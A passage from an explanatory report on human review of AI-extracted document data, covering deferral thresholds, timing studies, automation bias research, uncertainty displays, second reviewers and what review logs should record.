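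Lowering the threshold could leave fewer errors than checking faster if fewer than 8% of the extra accepted fields were wrong. But if the scores no longer show which fields are more likely to be wrong, those extra fields may be wrong as often as the rest of the queue. At the 31% error rate of deferred fields in the running example, a total of 760 values, or 7.6%, would be wrong. A team should label a sample of the fields just below the threshold before lowering it.

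Lonkar recommends monitoring queue length and measuring waiting time separately from the time reviewers spend on each case. If the software times out or meets an unsupported document, the case should be held or sent to review, never accepted by default. These rules matter most when the queue is long, because accepting cases is then the easiest way to shorten it.

### Checking a draft instead of typing

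The best evidence on review time for handwritten records comes from a timing test that Munim and colleagues ran on the Bengali land-record system. Four operators each processed 30 index pages and 30 full records, typing half of each set from the scan and checking the model's drafts for the other half. Two operators typed each page and the other two checked its draft, so page difficulty affected both methods equally.

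| | Index pages | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up, all pages | 3.0 times | 2.9 times |
| Speed-up, quick check | 3.3 times | 4.7 times |
| Speed-up, full review | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| Entirely right, typed | 56 of 60 | 14 of 60 |
| Entirely right, checked draft | 59 of 60 | 37 of 60 |

On index pages, most of the time saved came from having a draft at all, because even a full review was almost three times as fast as typing. The threshold mattered more for full records, though operators always had to review the owner details in full.

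The accuracy results are less informative. A difference of three index pages could easily be chance. Full records scored low under both methods because a single different character in the long owner text counts as an error. The drafts may also have had an advantage there, since the model learned its spelling from the same kind of transcriptions used as the reference.

The study also provides little evidence of how many errors operators overlook. About 13% of index drafts contain an error, so 30 pages would include about four, and with two people checking each page, there were roughly eight chances to miss one. Munim and colleagues did not measure whether, after months of use, people come to approve quick-check pages without looking, which is a form of automation bias (relying too much on a machine's output).

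Savings were smaller when people extracted data from medical research papers. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took 27% less time per item with a model's drafts, and their accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports a saving of about 23%, which was not statistically significant. Savings were probably smaller because a reviewer can check a plot number against the scan at a glance, but has to find and read the right passage to check a result from a paper.

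The largest of these comparisons found only a small gain in accuracy. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) covered 9,341 data items from six ongoing medical reviews. After one person checked a model's draft, 9.0% of items were wrong, compared with 11.0% when people did all the work. Major errors were almost equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. With both methods, the most frequent error was a missing item, which is hard to notice in a draft because there is no value to question.

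### The errors people overlook

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran an experiment that closely resembles field review. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a value for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly read. The researchers had planted errors in some of the values, and how often people caught them depended on the type:

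| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| Real value from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Value that breaks the definition | 31% |

If reviewers in the running example missed 18% of the 930 deferred errors, 167 would remain. That is 5.6% of deferred fields, almost twice the 3% assumed above, before counting any correct values they change by mistake. Errors in how a field is defined are more worrying. If an invoice prompt confuses the total before tax with the total after tax, a reviewer will find the amount clearly printed on the page and may well confirm it.

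Some workers had to type the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. They marked fewer values, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct values, and overall accuracy hardly changed. In this experiment, four of the seven values that counted were wrong. Rejecting fewer correct values would matter more in a queue where most values are correct. If missed errors are the greater concern, the screen could let reviewers reject a value with one key and pass it to someone else.

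People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall even though they changed more correct values to wrong ones. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three values were all right or all wrong, so a short run of correct values may not be enough to make people careless.

Trained staff probably do better than these workers. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. All four involved experts doing tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts had much weaker evidence of it.

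But even experienced people may not notice when they have checked too little. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI that wrote code. The participants readily found faults that made a test fail, but they often missed faults that produced no warning and remained confident in their checks. A misread account number that passes every rule also produces no warning.

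### When errors are rare

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports that students sorting images of white blood cells into cancerous and normal missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when only 10% of the cells were cancerous. Checking a number against a scanned document is easier than judging a cell, so document reviewers should miss a smaller share, but the effect could still be important.

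Raising the threshold may make reviewers less likely to spot errors, because the additional deferred fields are mostly right and errors become a smaller share of the queue. The quick check is the extreme case. In the Bengali test, only 19 of the 2,702 pages it would have received contained an error, so a reviewer could approve more than 100 pages in a row without seeing one.

Feedback on items with known answers can help reviewers miss fewer errors. In a field experiment with 290 people, Epping and colleagues mixed images with known answers in with the others and told people after each known image whether they had been right. Only 20% of the other images showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the known images showed them than when 20% did, but they also raised more false alarms. A document team could add values it knows are wrong and give reviewers feedback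 on them, as long as it keeps those values out of the real records. It should also check how many correct values reviewers then change to wrong ones, since most values in the queue are correct.

### What the reviewer should see

Experiments have had mixed results on whether showing a model's uncertainty helps reviewers. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 120 people to correct boxes a model had drawn around objects in street scenes. Half saw coloured borders marking uncertain boxes. That group was 7.2% faster and slightly more accurate than the other half, and spent more of its effort on uncertain boxes. The speed gain was weaker in a stricter statistical analysis, except on the harder images.

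*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found no such gain when 192 people answered difficult medical questions with a model's help. Accuracy was 65.7% when uncertainty wasn't shown and 61.7% to 64.8% when it was, a difference that could be due to chance. Marking uncertain words made people agree with the model more often. Showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step reduced the share of people who opened the linked sources from 56% to 32%.

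The tasks may explain the difference. A person can see whether a box fits a car and correct it as soon as a warning appears, but a reader warned about a medical claim still has to research it. Field review is closer to the first task if the screen shows the right part of the page.

Seeing the model's answer can mislead reviewers. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people judged images that a model had deferred. Telling them that the model had deferred an image helped, but also showing its uncertain answer could make them less accurate, especially when that answer was wrong. According to the paper, the result may not hold for other tasks. Hiding every extracted value, however, would lose most of the time saved, because reviewers would have to go back to typing the values themselves. A reasonable compromise is to hide only the most critical fields, such as bank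 details, until the reviewer has entered a reading.

For other fields, the screen needs at least three things:

- The source region, enlarged, with its label and column heading, and the rest of the page easy to open.
- The value as printed and as the system will store it. Seeing both lets the reviewer tell a misread digit from a lost minus sign.
- The reason for deferral, such as "net plus tax does not equal the total" or "second model read 7,250.00".

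A specific reason for review is more useful than a confidence score of 0.83. A participant in the study of *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that marks doubtful statements in a model's answer, asked, "You say this sentence is low-confidence, but what exactly are you questioning?" Most participants found the marks made it easier to decide what to check, but one pointed out that they could distract from errors elsewhere. So if a page is in review because of its date, the reviewer should still have to confirm the amount and the account number.

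### Hard cases and second reviewers

Some deferred cases are difficult only for the model. A new layout may confuse it while a person finds the total immediately. Others are difficult for everyone, such as a digit under a stamp or a field whose definition is unclear. If most of the queue is difficult for everyone, reviewers will do worse on it than on ordinary fields. Suppose they leave 3% of ordinary fields wrong but 8% of deferred ones. The pipeline's error rate is then 0.7% + 2.4% = 3.1%, about twice the original estimate. The reviewers' error rate should therefore be measured on deferred cases, separately for each reason for deferral.

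A second reviewer helps most when working independently of the first. If each person misses 7.5% of errors and their misses are unrelated, about five of the 930 errors remain. If the second person overlooks half of what the first one missed, perhaps because the field already looks approved, 35 remain. In the Bengali system, a second person approves every record, but nobody has measured how many errors this catches.

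How the team combines the two opinions also matters. Epping and colleagues found that when individuals missed more than half of the cancerous cells, a majority vote among more people missed even more. Requiring every reviewer to approve a value avoids this because a single objection blocks the value, but it also creates more false alarms to settle.

Second reviews take time that reviewers could spend on other fields. In the running example, 3% of deferred fields are still wrong after the first review, compared with 1% of accepted fields. A second review of deferred fields could therefore find up to three times as many errors per field as a first review of accepted ones, although errors that one reviewer has missed are likely to be harder to see. When the queue is long, the team could reserve second reviews for critical fields.

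### What to log

Lonkar distinguishes four outcomes of review. With the rates assumed earlier and no escalated cases, the 3,000 deferred fields divide as follows:

| Outcome | Fields | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer corrects a model error | 860 | Change |
| Reviewer accepts a model error | 70 | Confirmation |
| Reviewer changes a right value | 21 | Change |
| Reviewer escalates an ambiguous case | 0 | Escalation |

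The other 2,049 fields contain correct values, which the reviewer confirms. A team should also count a fifth kind of failure, in which the reviewer notices an error but replaces it with another wrong value.

Nobody can tell the 70 accepted errors from the 2,049 proper confirmations using the log alone. Someone has to recheck random samples of both confirmations and changes without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Among 300 confirmations, a careful recheck would find about ten errors. These samples provide the values of m and b for the formula above.

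For each case, Lonkar recommends recording the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction, along with the threshold and the versions of the model, prompt and other software. Also recording the supplier or template would show whether reviewers struggle with the same new documents as the model. The time spent on each field helps plan staffing but is a weak sign of care. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time and accuracy, though slower workers did somewhat better once the analysis accounted for other differences between people.

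A team can check whether reviewers become less careful over the months by planting a few known errors in the quick-check queue at a steady rate and tracking the share that reviewers catch. If that share falls while the errors stay equally hard to spot, automation bias is a likely cause.
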